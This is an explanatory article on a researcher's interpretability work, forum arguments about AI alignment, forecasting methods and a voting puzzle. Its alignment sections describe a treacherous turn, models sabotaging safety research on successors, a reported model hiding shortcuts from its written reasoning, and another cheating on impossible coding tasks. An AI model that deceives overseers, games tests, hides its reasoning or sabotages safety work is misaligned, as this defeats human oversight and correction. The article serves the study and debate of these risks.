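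Decomposing a whole model still takes a lot of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed only what a model uses on chosen inputs. For CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the same model fully. They then studied a 12-layer model about the size of GPT2-small, which had learned to abbreviate the Python packages numpy and pandas to "np" and "pd", as programmers usually do when they load them. By swapping the outputs of two pairs of pieces, they made the model exchange the two abbreviations, with little effect on other text. They acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy target, and that the method may miss mechanisms when a model has several ways of doing the same thing.

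These results make the LIB team's diagnosis more plausible, since methods that allow more parts than dimensions have found interpretable structure in language models. But the newer methods also decompose weights instead of activations, and learn their parts through long training instead of calculating them directly. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

By June 2025 Bushnaq and Braun had moved from Apollo to Goodfire, where they continued this work with Sharkey. Stöhler is not an author of the papers on SPD, VPD or the targeted method, and is not named in the acknowledgements of the SPD and VPD papers.

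## Stöhler's forum comments on alignment, forecasting and voting

Stöhler's views on where AI is heading appear in comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money. The LIB paper, Stöhler's only known interpretability publication, does not cover these views. Most of the comments are short, informal replies, and Stöhler may have changed position since writing them.

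The comments' dates are only partly known. Stöhler probably wrote about forecasting in the summer of 2023, under a post on a forecasting tournament, and about voting the same year, under a LessWrong post on a Twitter poll. The main argument about AI, whose date is uncertain, is in *Joern Stoehler's Shortform*, a LessWrong page for brief posts. The same page has a piece that ChatGPT wrote at Stöhler's request on 16 September 2025 about why holding up a bag tires the arm, so the account was still active 16 months after the LIB paper.

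### Understanding human goals without sharing them

In the shortform argument, Stöhler expects an AGI, meaning an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, to understand what people want and still want something else. Stöhler tries to explain how training could cause this. The distinction between understanding human goals and sharing them was familiar on LessWrong by 2013. For example, an AI built to make paperclips could know that people object to its plans and carry on because their objections don't produce paperclips.

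In Stöhler's account, a mind starts with many impulses, and its goals form when it reflects on them and makes them consistent. People end up with similar goals because they start with similar impulses and reflect in similar ways. An AI is shaped by its architecture and training data rather than by genes and a childhood, so its impulses may be quite unlike ours. Training adjusts its weights step by step to improve performance, and produces whatever impulses are easy to reach this way and make the system capable.

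Stöhler thinks any sufficiently capable AI will learn both algebra and what the people around it want, because these are facts about the world, but that there is no single correct set of impulses for training to find. The AI could then use its knowledge of people in a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it is strong enough to defy its operators.

The difference might not show early, for three reasons. Developers train away the misbehaviour they can see. An AI's odd behaviour could come from a strange motive or a lack of skill. And agents with different goals often have reason to act alike, as when a loyal employee and a disloyal one both work hard to get promoted.

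People already dispute whether a model's bad output reflects its motives or its lack of skill. One ChatGPT user asked for quotations from a scanned document and got invented ones. When the user asked for real quotations, ChatGPT invented more. The user thought this was close to lying, because the inventions looked exactly like what would satisfy a customer. Others thought the model had failed to read the file.

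The comparison with human upbringing can be challenged, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Some people expect alignment by default, meaning that current methods will be enough. They argue that a model acquires a rich idea of good behaviour from that writing, and that further training only has to make it act on the idea. They also propose working in small steps, with each aligned model helping to supervise a slightly stronger successor. The successor is weaker than its supervisor for most of its training, which leaves time to instil good values early. If something goes wrong, developers can learn from it and try again.

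Stöhler expects a plan like this to fail. Studying how an AI reflects on itself probably takes AGI-level ability, so weaker assistants could not do it. They would remove visible misalignment from one another, using their knowledge of what people want, until one of them, or a group, realised that a treacherous turn had become the better option. Some assistants might notice the flaw before their own goals had settled and warn people, which Stöhler calls a "very late, and easily ignored, fire alarm".

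Google has since reported a case in which training hid a problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), the company describes accidentally applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to someone who read only the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

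This is good evidence for one part of Stöhler's argument, that training against visible misbehaviour can hide it. It is much weaker evidence for the rest. A model can take shortcuts because they earn a good score, without having any lasting goal of its own. The penalty was also an accident that AI assistants did not cause, and Google caught it.

Google's report also gives some support to the opposing case. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Both alignment by default and Stöhler's argument predict good behaviour in such tests, though Stöhler's may do so only for a system that has not yet formed settled goals or has no realistic chance of getting away with sabotage.

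Supporters of alignment by default also have to explain visible failures. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when instructed to report that a task was impossible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models do what their developers intend. However, people could see and measure the cheating, so it does not show that the model had a hidden goal.

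The plan to use each model to align the next has another weakness. Even if a misaligned model could not take over the world itself, it could sabotage the safety research on its successor, or train the successor to share its goals, and leave the takeover to that more capable system. How likely this is depends partly on how much more capable each model is than the one supervising it, which is hard to measure. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, while scores from head-to-head comparisons have risen roughly linearly.

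Neither side can settle the matter by watching how models behave, because a model that cares about good behaviour and one that has only learned what its trainers reward will act alike whenever trainers reward good behaviour. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out what drives its choices. Even a reliable detector would not solve the problem, because training a model against the detector could teach the model to evade it, much as Google's model learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

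### Control first, values later

In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stöhler says the ultimate aim is to "make the future go well". He says this usually means an AI with the values of people in general, which would leave the future "not tainted by my own personal fingerprints".

Stöhler would prefer to build a more modest AI first, one that is either corrigible or tool-like. A corrigible AI would let its operators correct, redirect or stop it, while a tool-like AI would do a limited job and pursue nothing beyond it. Operators could use either kind for something less drastic than deciding humanity's future, such as halting AI progress until people have found safer alignment techniques. Stöhler uses "the alignment problem" to mean that, by default, we get neither a controllable AI nor one with good values.

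This order makes sense if the first attempt is likely to contain mistakes. Operators who find a fault in a corrigible AI can fix it, but an AI that pursues its own version of human values has a reason to resist, because by its standards the correction would make the future worse.

The plan also fits the shortform argument. If AI assistants cannot solve alignment, people will have to solve it themselves, and a halt would give them time. But an AI that could stop progress everywhere, against the wishes of governments and companies, might need to be roughly as capable as the systems whose hidden goals Stöhler expects to be dangerous. Its operators would have to know that it was corrigible and not just behaving that way for now. A weaker system could perhaps help enforce a halt that governments had already agreed on, but most of the effort would then be political.

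Corrigibility also doesn't determine who the operators are. A small group that could stop everyone else's AI research would hold enormous power, and a corrigible AI would serve that group whatever the group's intentions. The worry about personal influence over the future would apply to them too.

Stöhler also commented on a LessWrong post that apparently proposed an AI that preserves some measure of how many future states of the world remain possible. He feared that such an AI would stop people from reducing the measure themselves. For example, if someone glued a vase in place to keep it from falling, that would rule out all the futures in which the vase stands somewhere else or lies in pieces, so the AI would have a reason to interfere. Building an aligned superintelligence could also reduce the measure, because the superintelligence would steer the world into a narrow range of outcomes.

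A simple vote count ignores that people value some options much more than others. Stöhler writes elsewhere that the only complete solution is "don't build it", and that even this could be counterproductive in some cases.

### Forecasts built from many steps

The tournament Stöhler took part in was almost certainly the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In a thread about the XPT's results on AI, he recalls how "my group" made its forecasts. The tournament had 169 participants, made up of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

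Another forum user had noticed that the organisers gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The user suspected that seeing this figure had pulled the experts' own estimates towards it. Stöhler suggested that similar people had probably answered the earlier surveys, and that some participants had deferred to published estimates or to the group average. Stöhler also recalled that forecasts had changed little during the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that few participants changed their minds, despite cash incentives for persuading others.

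Stöhler thought that perhaps an eighth of the group had copied Joe Carlsmith's method and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith, a philosopher, divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, pursue goals and understand their strategic position (65%).
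2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Some of them permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

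Multiplying the six gives about 5%.

Stöhler "kinda" speculated that the method is biased towards such a result. People cannot properly imagine a world in which several unfamiliar things have already happened, so at each step they drift towards a default of 50%. Suppose the right probability is 0.9 at all six steps, and a forecaster goes halfway to 0.5 each time:

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53, \qquad 0.7^6 \approx 0.12$$

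A risk of 53% has become one of 12%, although no single answer looks unreasonable.

The same habit can also make a risk look too large. Suppose five steps each have a probability of 0.95 and the sixth has only 0.02, so the true risk is about 1.5%. Moving each estimate halfway to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.725 and 0.26, and the product rises to about 5%. Stöhler's suspicion is therefore a reason to distrust the figure, but it implies that the true risk is higher only if most of the steps are likely.

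Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5%, so their geometric mean is about 61%. One would expect roughly this average from someone drifting towards 50%, but also from someone who is honestly unsure about most of the steps, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

Such chains let critics see which step they disagree with, whereas a single overall number hides the reasons for it. They also guard against overestimates, since people often find a vivid, detailed story more likely than it is, and multiplying the probabilities of its parts reminds them that every part has to come true. If forecasters have trouble imagining the later steps, they can spend more time on them or check the answer by estimating the total directly. They can also build a second chain of the steps needed for AI to go well. If both chains give low numbers, something is wrong, because the two outcomes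 together should cover nearly all the possibilities. The method also did not prevent Carlsmith from raising his estimate from 5% to more than 10% by 2022.

Other estimates differ too much for one bias to explain them all. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The XPT figure for an AI catastrophe by the same date was 2.13%. The two are not directly comparable, because the XPT counted only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which a takeover might not do. The wording of a question can change estimates even more. In a related survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples.

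The tournament's results so far cannot show whether long chains mislead. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These questions concerned near-term matters such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

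### Red and blue buttons

Stöhler's most mathematical comment is about a voting puzzle. Everyone must choose red or blue without knowing what the others choose. If more than half choose blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who chose red live. Stöhler discussed a Twitter version that used pills. A version with buttons was going around in May 2026, when *Oooh, a provocative philosophical conundrum* (2026) quoted a Bluesky user who had at first thought that everyone would obviously press blue.

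The case for red is that it is safe for whoever presses it, and if everyone presses it, nobody dies. Blue voters risk their lives only to save other blue voters. The case for blue is that in any large population some people will press blue anyway, through confusion, error or kindness, so only a blue majority can save everyone. That takes just over half the votes, whereas saving everyone through red would take all of them.

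The LessWrong post that Stöhler answered assumes that your vote doesn't affect how other people vote. Your vote then matters to others only if it breaks a tie. Suppose there are $N$ other voters and every possible number of blue votes among them is equally likely. The chance of a tie is about $1/N$, and breaking it saves about $N/2$ people, so pressing blue saves half a life on average. Pressing blue also gives you about a 50% chance of dying. Someone who values a stranger's life as much as their own would have no reason to prefer either button.

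Stöhler objected that votes are not independent. Some people reason so much like you that they will choose whatever you choose, so you are in effect deciding for all of them. Let $C$ be this fraction of voters, and let $B$ be the fraction who will press blue whatever you do. The rest will press red. Let $S$ measure selfishness, as the fraction of all people you would let die to save yourself. The advantage of blue over red is then

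$$\Delta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } B > 0.5\\ B & \text{if } B < 0.5 \text{ and } B + C > 0.5\\ -(C+S) & \text{if } B + C < 0.5\end{cases}$$

If $B$ is above half, everyone lives whatever you do. In the middle case, your group's votes give blue a majority and save the fraction $B$, who would otherwise die. In the last case, blue loses anyway, so pressing it kills you and the rest of your group.

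Since nobody knows $B$ and $C$, Stöhler proposed averaging over plausible cases. Suppose there are two, equally likely. In one, $B$ and $C$ are both 0.3, so blue wins with your group's help and the advantage is 0.3. In the other, $B$ is 0.1 and $C$ is 0.2, so blue loses and the advantage is $-(0.2+S)$. The average is

$$\tfrac12(0.3) - \tfrac12(0.2+S) = 0.05 - \tfrac{S}{2}$$

Blue is better if $S$ is below 0.1. In a world of eight billion people, that is true of anyone who would not let 800 million others die to save themselves. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on what you believe about other voters, rather than on how selfish you are. If $S$ is close to zero, red is better when the chance of the first case is below 40%.

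Being similar to other voters favours blue only if the group of similar voters is large enough to make blue win. If blue still loses, a larger group means more deaths.

Stöhler's formula also depends on a disputed idea about rational choice, that people who reason alike can be treated as making one decision together. Someone who counts only the effects of their own action will reject this, because their vote doesn't cause anyone else's, and will go back to the chance of a tie. The idea is attractive when the voters are near copies of one another, but it is harder to apply to strangers, since two people can both think carefully about the puzzle and press different buttons.

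Stöhler acknowledged that good estimates would require guessing how other voters decide, including what they guess about everyone else. The Twitter poll is little help with this. About 70% of respondents reportedly chose blue, but many might have chosen differently if lives had been at stake.
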